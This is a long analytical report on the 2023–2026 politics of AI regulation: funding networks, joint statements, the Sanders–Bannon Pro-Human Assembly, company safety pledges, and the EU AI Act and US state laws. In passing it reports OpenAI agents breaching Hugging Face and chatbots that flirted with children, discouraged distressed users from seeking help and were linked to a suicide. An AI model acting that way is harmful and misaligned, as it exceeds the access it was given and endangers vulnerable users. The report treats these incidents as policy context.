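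The signatories also don't fit a plot by one set of donors. They include Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, whose president is a leading donor to the campaign against strict AI regulation. Experienced campaigners did organise the letter, disclose that they had done so, and take advantage of a frightening incident, as road-safety groups do after a bad crash. Calling the sequence premeditated would require evidence that they had planned it before 21 July, and shared acquaintances are not evidence of that.

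The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already made a similar charge about Coxon's resignation. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom whose network helped him time his exit for maximum publicity. Yet Goertzel also calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt" and summarises an account in which Coxon left two months before his shares vested. If that account is right, Coxon gave up a lot of money by leaving, which suggests that his belief was sincere. He was still making his case in November, in a conversation with the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) covered the conversation for Stanford's other student paper.

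Such accusations matter to the alliance whether or not they are true. In September, Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name, and the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports a worry that these attacks could undo the emerging agreement on AI rules. A conservative pastor who appears publicly with safety advocates may now have to explain to a congregation who funds those advocates.

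### Election spending in 2026

The two big AI spending networks in the 2026 congressional elections worked mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not give to candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules to override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together contributed over $2 million.

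*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency combined, of which cryptocurrency accounts for about $170 million.

Much of the AI money went into one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the most expensive fight of the cycle did not put an opponent of regulation in the seat. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores said afterwards that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

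The elections gave the alliance a common opponent, Leading the Future. Demand Progress, a progressive group, built a website to track the network's spending. Common Dreams quotes the group's AI adviser on chatbots accused of flirting with children and discouraging people in distress from seeking help. Public First was fighting the same network over rules for advanced AI. Both groups could oppose Leading the Future without sharing a budget or agreeing on which harm was worse.

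But Public First's money could also divide the allies. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the group took sides among Democrats by putting about $1.6 million behind Representative Valerie Foushee in a North Carolina primary. Journalists on the left often treat the two networks as rivals within one industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, introduces them together as super PACs funded by executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. A union member who reads that has little reason to see Public First as an ally.

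Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its gift on elections, but a gift that pays for public education can free other money for campaigns. The election results are also weak evidence of what voters think of AI risk. According to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, most of the networks' advertisements were about health care, the cost of living or corruption and did not mention AI.

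### Why a shared funder does not prove insincerity

Donors usually support people who already agree with them. Suppose that 40 of 100 organisations favour outside inspection of AI models, and a foundation gives grants to 20 of those 40. All of its grantees favour inspection, compared with 20 of the other 80 organisations, or 25%. Nobody changed their mind in this example, so such a gap does not by itself show that the foundation bought its grantees' opinions.

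The foundation has still had influence. Its 20 grantees can hire staff, publish reports and send someone to every hearing, so legislators hear the case for inspection more often than they otherwise would. Grantees may also avoid criticising a donor, which is hard to detect because it leaves no record. To show that grantees are insincere, a critic would need further evidence, such as an organisation that reversed its position when a grant arrived or dropped the subject when the grant ended.

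Some of the Stanford Review's evidence weakens its own argument. If Hedley was involved in effective altruism eleven years before *Pacing the Frontier*, he probably did not adopt the movement's concerns to get a grant in 2026. The same reasoning applies to Gebru, whose institute now receives money from Humanity AI, because she was attacking effective altruism nearly three years before Humanity AI existed.

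Signatures from five organisations that depend on one foundation are weaker evidence of broad agreement than signatures from five with separate incomes. The foundation's grantees may all mean what they sign, but it picked them partly because they agreed.

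## Joint statements and coalitions as exchanges of legitimacy

Partners in a campaign can support each other with their reputations as well as with grants. Critics who call the agreement on AI risk strategic suspect that the coalition serves mainly to trade reputation. Each group has something different to give, gain and lose in such a trade.

| Participants | What they give | What they get | What they risk |
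|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Expert authority | A hearing outside universities | A reputation for partisanship |
| Populist politicians and broadcasters | Voters and listeners | Expert backing for their attacks on technology billionaires | A quarrel with their own side |
| Bereaved parents | Moral standing and first-hand testimony | A larger platform for child-safety laws | Laws that invoke their children but protect none |
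| Unions | Members and moral standing | Allies against job losses | An agenda in which work comes last |
| AI companies | An insider's admission of danger | A reputation for responsibility and a say in the rules | Stricter rules than they wanted |

Such an exchange can be honest. Most voters cannot judge whether a machine might escape human control, so it is reasonable for them to consider who is worried. Signatures are a poor guide when a statement makes no demands, because people can sign it whatever they believe. Four joint projects between 2023 and 2026 differed considerably in how much they demanded.

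### The extinction statement of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said at the time that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message.

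Both sides gained from the exchange. The executives' names helped the scientists answer the charge that only outsiders feared the technology, and appearing alongside the scientists made the executives look candid. The executives committed themselves to very little, because the phrase "global priority" does not specify who must act or what they must do. Their companies raced ahead afterwards, as Häggström complains, but the executives had not promised otherwise.

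Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign the statement, arguing that superhuman AI could hardly top a list of existential risks when it did not exist. Meredith Whittaker and other critics in AI ethics also rejected the premise. Because the statement was a single sentence that demanded nothing, their refusals show that they disagreed with its basic claim.

The statement's narrow achievement was to discredit the claim that only eccentrics worried about extinction. But it fails Stix and Maas's test for an incompletely theorised agreement, because the signatories shared a concern without agreeing on an action.

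### The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also published the 2023 pause letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

The institute's first list of signatories shows how the exchange had changed. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did five Nobel laureates. The list also included Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the businessmen Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson, and the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The three company heads who had signed in 2023 were absent, most likely because their companies were competing to build the systems that the call would prohibit.

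The demand is hard to apply because scientists might struggle to agree that a superintelligent system was safe before anyone had built one, and because the call gives no way of measuring public buy-in. An opponent could fairly describe it as a permanent ban, though a supporter could fairly reply that it was meant to impose a heavy burden of proof. Still, a prohibition is specific enough for a company to defy, unlike a "global priority". The signatories left open who would impose the ban, and Sanders and Bannon later disagreed about this.

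### The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

The Future of Life Institute prepared its next text, a declaration, differently. In early January 2026, about 90 political, community and religious leaders met in a New Orleans hotel. According to an extract from The Verge in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), none of them knew who else the organisers had invited until they walked in. Hardin adds that the declaration developed over several workshops and the group ratified it in New Orleans.

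This counts against the view that the participants were only trading the use of their names. People who attend a secret meeting get no publicity from it at the time, and those who help draft a text have more reason to know what is in it. A drawback of the secrecy was that a union's members and a pastor's congregation could not comment on a document that would carry their authority.

Some of the 33 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* are specific. They call for no legal personhood for AI, compulsory labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. The declaration also includes a prohibition on developing superintelligence and a principle headed "No Regulatory Capture", meaning that regulators should not serve the industry they oversee. But signatories agree only "with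 the spirit" of the declaration, so a church that objects to criminal liability for executives can still sign, and readers can't tell from its signature that it objects.

That phrase could conceal a lot of disagreement or very little. Logos of 42 organisations appear at the top of the website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Suppose that each organisation accepts 95% of the principles, and that its objections fall at random. The chance that all 42 accept any given principle is then

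0.95⁴² ≈ 0.116

so only about four of the 33 would have everyone's support. If the same number of objections all fell on two especially contentious principles, the other 31 would have everyone's support. Real objections probably cluster to some extent. The institute could find out by asking each endorser to mark the principles it would not defend.

The endorsers range from Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign about extinction, to the American Federation of Teachers and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. No major AI company is among the 42, and three of the best-known research institutes in AI ethics are also absent: AI Now, Data & Society, and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, endorsed the declaration as an individual.

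Some of the absent organizations may never have received an invitation, so their absence does not show that they refused. Maréchal's objection to making common cause with Bannon suggests one reason for progressives to stay away, however. In either case, the list looks more like an alliance of AI safety with unions, churches and child-safety groups than a reconciliation between AI safety and AI ethics.

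The institute also commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely voters on the principles, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Neither a majority of Trump voters nor a majority of Harris voters preferred fast development with minimal regulation on any issue. Hardin reports that 83% agreed that "humanity must remain in control of AI", the most popular principle, and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. The organiser's own poll is weak evidence of how people would vote, but better evidence that a politician could endorse the most popular principles with little political risk.

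### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the same institute brought Sanders and Bannon to Washington for its Pro-Human Assembly. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that several hundred people attended. NPR described the event as an effort to persuade Congress to work faster to curb the effects of AI. That aim is vaguer than a call for prohibition, and it was not what one of the two main speakers wanted.

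Bannon spoke straight after Sanders and praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that both men warned of catastrophe and attacked the power of technology billionaires. Their remedies had much less in common.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should restrain AI at home? | Congress, by passing a law | President Trump, by executive action |
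| What should happen with China? | A treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | A "quarantine" that cuts China off from American chips and technology |
| What about the companies' offers to slow down? | "A start, but it's not enough" | Chief executives want the public to carry the risk while they keep the profits |

Bannon wanted to avoid Congress because he expected legislation to be "enormously complicated and take a while". This is a serious argument against Sanders's slower route, because the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. But a later president can cancel an executive order in a day, and Bannon's route depended on the current president, who had just refused, dismissing fears for humanity as "a hoax" on the eve of the Assembly.

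On China their positions are further apart. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Bannon wanted the quarantine before any domestic regulation, and sees the event as a sign that the new convergence has limits. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, likewise wrote for NPR that the pair's "policy proposals are far apart".

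The two approaches could be compatible, though. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the talks that produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Bannon's approach might even help with the main objection to Sanders's. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, told CNN that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. That would be harder for China without American chips. But Beijing would have less reason to sign a treaty with a government trying to cripple its industry. The two men would need to agree on which policy comes first, and whether to bargain with chips or withhold them permanently.

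Other speakers made demands that did not depend on either man's plan. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, interviewed two of them beforehand. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to give safety as much weight as innovation, and hoped that Democrats who said so would gain votes. Her model was an agreement in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data. This is an ordinary labour agreement that addresses a present harm, and it would be worth having even if superintelligence never arrived.

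Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, said that parents "don't trade lives" and would not give up a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media and children, to get a bad AI law. Her position is close to the opposite of what the critics allege. She stated it a day before taking the stage, when someone who only wanted a platform would have had good reason to keep quiet about her conditions.

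The programme covered present harms. Two parents told their stories in a session on children's safety, and the actor and activist Ashley Judd discussed bias against women. Staff of the Future of Life Institute talked about automated weapons and superintelligence. The speakers also included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A programme this broad shows that nobody had to drop a subject to take part, but not whether the subjects would get equal backing in a negotiation over a bill.

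### What participants did after the Assembly

Since September, joint action has mostly been between people who were already close. Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced a bill to ban superintelligence before the Assembly, and Sanders promised in his speech there to introduce it. The event therefore did little to bring the bill about, and the bill is not bipartisan. Elizabeth Warren, another senator on the left, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, as Stan reports. Sanders and Bannon are not known to have made any joint proposal by early December.

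Sanders kept pressing alone. In a Senate speech in early December, he called AI a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that he called public opposition to data centres "an unmistakable message", citing evidence that included the success of 46 of 47 local measures against them in the November elections. People who voted against a data centre may have been thinking of electricity bills, noise or water. Sanders was using their votes to give legitimacy to a demand about superintelligence that was not on their ballots, although he had also campaigned against data centres as an issue in their own right.

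The more durable product was an organisation. On the day of the Assembly, Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced an alliance of groups in technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and campaigning. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the investor Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, who also attended the Assembly. The website of the Pro-Human AI Coalition names a chief executive, an executive director and five areas of work:

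- coordinating policy across American states, the federal government and international bodies
- designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair"
- helping countries other than the United States and China to cooperate
- testing which messages move people from concern to action
- encouraging markets for better AI

The coalition has paid staff and a division of labour, which is more than most joint statements lead to. However, nearly every organisation in the field could accept its stated goal of a future in which AI is "safe, democratized, and fair". The word "open" in the second area will probably cause the first real argument, since members who want public model weights and members who want guarded ones could both read it as support for their position.

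The steering committee has five members: the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, the consultancy-style group Ergo Impact, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. No union, church or parents' group has a seat, though these groups supplied much of the Assembly's moral standing. Their absence would matter less if they had chosen to stay out to run their own campaigns, as Garcia does. If they wanted a say and did not get one, the critics' account of the exchange would fit fairly well.

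### The companies' warnings of September 2026

A separate suspicion concerns AI companies, which signed neither the 2025 call nor the declaration but issued their own warnings. On the weekend before the Assembly, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he promised to slow work on the most advanced systems. He cited AI's growing ability to improve itself and the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He also asked for rules on transparency and outside audits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly endorsed the essay.

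Two weeks later, the Associated Press asked what the companies stood to gain. In its report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts, experts and former government evaluators suggested that the companies seemed to want public favour and the power to set the terms of their own safety rules. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, and an election was near. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a form of the distraction argument, saying that the industry is more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about surveillance, data centres or the military systems that already kill people.

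Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, expected the largest firms to use safety as a "moat" against smaller competitors. His remarks appear in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), an abridged version of the agency's report. For example, a mandatory audit costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% of the revenue of one with $200 million. The larger company might welcome such a rule because it would hurt smaller rivals much more.

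The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales: Baptists who disapproved of drink, and illegal sellers who wanted the shops shut. The bootleggers' motives gave the Baptists a reason to read the ban's exceptions carefully, but did not make the Baptists insincere or settle whether the ban was a good idea. Critics of AI companies can similarly check whether the rules a company prefers exempt small developers who pose little danger, since a company seeking protection from competitors would have no interest in exempting them.

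The companies' replies vary in strength. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years, which shows that its position predates the share sale but not that it was ever disinterested. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence because it requires a sacrifice, though this one did not keep OpenAI from the frontier for long. By early December, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. The same newsletter describes a second essay by Amodei, with a five-part plan for legislation and an account of steps Anthropic had already taken alone. Unilateral steps are stronger evidence than proposals because a company bears the burden whether or not others follow.

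The suspicion that the companies will set the terms is better supported than the suspicion about their motives. House Speaker Johnson has said that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for policing safety. If that view prevails, the companies will write their own rules by default, even if they sincerely asked for something else. Neither Sanders nor Bannon accepted the September pledges as sufficient, so the coalition did not give the companies the approval for their warnings that the scientists had given them in 2023.

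### Costly support as a test of sincerity

Defenders of the alliance can reply that almost every successful coalition has united people with different motives, and that the better question is what members will give up. A little algebra shows when this question has a useful answer. Let *b* be the personal benefit of signing, such as publicity, *c* the personal cost, and *v* the value that someone places on the cause itself. That person signs if

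*b* + *v* > *c*

For an opportunist, *v* is zero, so the opportunist signs only if *b* is greater than *c*. A signature therefore separates believers from opportunists only when *c* is greater than *b* but less than *b* + *v*.

A hypothetical senator would gain 3 units of good publicity from signing an open letter. If signing also does the senator 1 unit of political harm, believers and opportunists will both sign. If the president threatens to support a rival in the next primary, the harm might rise to 6 units, and only a senator who values the cause at more than 3 units will sign.

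By this test, the 2023 statement revealed little about the executives who signed it, and a politician's endorsement of human control reveals little when 83% of voters agree. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is far better evidence, particularly if he gave up shares by leaving. Blackburn took some political risk by appearing at an event for stronger safeguards one day after a president of her own party had called the danger a hoax, but she already had a record on children's online safety and may have lost few allies.

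Bannon is a harder case. He publicly contradicted the president's view of the risk, which could lose him influence with the person he most wants to persuade. But he aimed his anger at chief executives, whose industry his listeners dislike, and asked Trump to act instead of attacking him. Sanders risked nothing by insulting Trump, but he did risk irritating allies such as Maréchal by sharing a programme with Bannon. Both men took some risk, but not enough to deter an opportunist.

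The test works only for people who sign. A believer stays silent when the cost exceeds *b* + *v*, so a missing name doesn't show that an engineer with a mortgage or a Republican in a safe Trump district is indifferent. Support that requires sacrifice also doesn't show that the agreement is more than superficial, because two people may sacrifice their careers for "human control" and still mean different things by it.

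### Buterin's claim about small coalitions

While the public alliance was widening, some people close to AI safety argued that part of their own community was turning inward. The dispute concerns a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), which holds that employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and tell the media and governments why. Scott Alexander, the blogger whose 2022 call for cooperation Häggström quotes, opposed SURA in autumn 2026.

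Alexander wanted to keep open a fallback he calls plan C, in which the companies that take alignment most seriously would stay ahead of the rest. They would pause together close to the point of real danger, put their whole effort into making one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as openly nationalist calls for America to win the race, namely that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, and so we should build it first. He attributes this to the Bay Area's AI scene moving from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. The first roughly means seeking rules that people with opposed convictions could all live with, and the second means a plan in which a trusted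 few win on everyone's behalf.

Buterin draws the older ideal from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. Alexander had recommended "asymmetric weapons", methods such as honest argument that favor people who are right. Racing ahead is not asymmetric, because it works for anyone with enough chips and engineers. Buterin adds that both sides in an average conflict believe they are right, so everyone will use a rule that lets the righteous seize an advantage.

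Alexander's answer partly weakens this criticism. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He concedes that those companies might fail to agree on one. Pace still finds his position distasteful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also opposes it, but notes that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause and that the practical differences are smaller than they look.

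So Alexander has not given up on large coalitions. He and Buterin disagree about what people should do if the large coalition fails, and planning a fallback can make the coalition less likely to succeed. An employee who expects plan C to be necessary has a reason to stay and help the company keep its lead, which makes rivals less willing to stop. Mowshowitz argues that people who quit the laboratories and raise the alarm clearly have an effect. The weeks after Coxon's resignation support him, at least on whether quitting draws attention.

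Buterin offers his view with "medium confidence", and one influential blogger's essay is not enough evidence of how a whole region thinks. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and the organisers of the Assembly were looking for wider support in the same year. Both trends could be real if campaigners were seeking allies while people nearer the companies came to rely on a trusted few. A survey of safety staff at the leading companies could show how common this reliance is, provided it asked what they would do without a general pause.

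The Assembly was also not a large coalition in Buterin's full sense. Its members ranged from a Vermont socialist to Bannon, the architect of Trump's 2016 victory, but the alliance stopped at the national border. Buterin has sympathy for the Chinese laboratories that publish their models' weights, and thinks something so important to prosperity should belong to all humanity. Bannon wanted those laboratories cut off from American technology that day.

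## Whose priorities survived in laws, summits and public institutes

Lawmakers have to choose which demands to keep, so if joint agendas subordinate one community, its provisions should be the ones dropped in bargaining. A dropped provision is evidence of this only if it was part of the joint demand and the other community either gained from its removal or accepted the removal to save a clause of its own. The cases below are a few prominent ones, so they can't show how often either community loses.

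### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on particular uses of AI. Under the final Act, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must check their data for bias, and some organisations that use these systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still working on the text, and they added rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried but failed to leave such models to codes of conduct.

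Duties on discrimination and duties on systemic risk therefore passed together in 2024. Rights groups did suffer losses. For example, the European Parliament had voted to ban live facial recognition in public places, but the final text lets police use it to search for missing people and certain suspects. However, national governments wanted that exception, and safety advocates gained nothing from it.

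The code of practice that fills in the rules for general-purpose models fits the complaint from AI ethics much better. Independent experts drafted it, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of their four working groups, though not the one that identified risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harms to rights. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one. According to *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, in Tech Policy Press, only four risks stayed compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

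The change mattered in practice because developers had to say what level of each compulsory risk would be unacceptable. Outside assessors only had to examine the risks that the developer had identified, so a developer that left out discrimination could pass without being assessed for it.

The drafters made some risks optional because they tied systemic risks to the special capabilities of the most advanced models and thought other laws, including other parts of the AI Act, dealt better with the optional ones. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes both reasons. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers, so greater capability can worsen discrimination. It also argues that the other laws leave gaps, since the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only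 from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and most of the AI Act's duties to protect rights apply to finished systems, not to the models they are built on.

In the final code of July 2025, fundamental rights stayed off the compulsory list, but developers also had to consider whether their models posed other systemic risks. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* describes this as an attempt to "split the difference". Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that important provisions on rights had survived. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that he and several colleagues also accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency.

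Of the cases considered here, this is the clearest in which one community's priorities were placed above the other's. The drafters chose between them within a single text, and most of the risks they kept on the compulsory list were ones that AI safety researchers emphasise.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act itself, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Provision | Act of 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
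|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | From August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | From August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | Under the Act's own high-risk rules | Mainly under machinery law |
| Assessments of effects on fundamental rights | Required of some users | Kept, but may refer to data-protection assessments |
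| Public register of systems whose providers say they are not high-risk | Full entries | Kept, with less information |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | From August 2025 | Still in force |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the postponed duties cover AI in employment, education, credit and law enforcement, while Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the duties on general-purpose models continue. People concerned with AI ethics must therefore wait sixteen more months for rules that matter greatly to them, while those concerned with AI safety do not have to wait. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine rights groups, notes that systems on the market before the new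 deadline may avoid the full duties indefinitely unless somebody substantially modifies them. The delay also weakens the drafters' excuse for the code of practice, because the EU postponed most of the "other parts of the AI Act" that were supposed to protect people from discrimination.

Safety advocates do not seem to have caused this. The regulation and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* both attribute it to the late arrival of the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. EDRi blames industry and the German government, which pressed for the machinery exception. Both explanations are plausible, but late standards cannot explain why providers no longer have to state publicly their reasons for considering a system exempt.

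The 2026 amendments include a firmer rule against one kind of present harm than anything in the code. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) objected that the code's third draft also made measures against child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images voluntary. The amendments now ban systems intended to produce either, and systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. EDRi thinks legislators rushed the ban through the wrong procedure.

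The amendments also divide the AI ethics community. They let more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. People who audit algorithms for discrimination may need this data, but EDRi fears that its use will become normal.

### Laws on advanced AI in California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have regulated AI models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its sponsors were the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After legislators adopted some of the amendments Anthropic had proposed, the company concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed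 its drawbacks.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that rules for only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", and that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Critics in AI ethics make similar objections to AI safety, but Newsom's later decisions make it doubtful that a broader bill would have become law. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill on employers' use of automated decisions about workers.

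New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Its legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and more than 150 parents later asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged. She signed it that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of the text with language from SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, after the agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
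| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of grave harm | Yes | No | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Rules on discrimination | No | No | No |

New York and California both dropped the strongest AI safety provisions from their bills. New York's governor removed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. California kept protection for whistleblowers and plans for a public computing cluster, which appeals to people who worry that a few companies own all the hardware. By a simple count of dropped clauses, these laws support Leicht's and MIRI's fear of dilution more than the complaint from AI ethics. However, the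 clauses were dropped because companies and governors disliked them, and no union or women's group asked for their removal.

A critic in AI ethics could answer that the field's priorities were put second before the bargaining began, since none of the three texts contained a rule on discrimination to drop. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women backed a bill about other people's main concern. That would be a serious complaint if the joint bill had been their only chance, but campaigners pursued other bills at the same time. SB 7 failed, while SB 243, on companion chatbots and suicide, became law in the same month.

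Colorado weakened an AI ethics law that was not part of any joint agenda with AI safety, so such an agenda cannot explain the loss. The state's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, and had no section on catastrophe. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

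### Resistance to federal pre-emption

State laws matter so much in the United States because Congress has passed no general AI law. In 2025 Republicans tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents. Microsoft and Meta supported the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

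The vote makes the opposition look more solid than it was. The moratorium's author, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once he saw that it would fail. He had recently reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws on children's safety and privacy. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the deal would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed, and Blackburn co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium. If the deal had held, some members of the coalition might have got the exemptions they wanted, leaving others to push for laws on hiring or advanced models without their help.

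More attempts to override state AI laws followed. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) described a second push that November, which also failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor an agency has this power. Meanwhile, states kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

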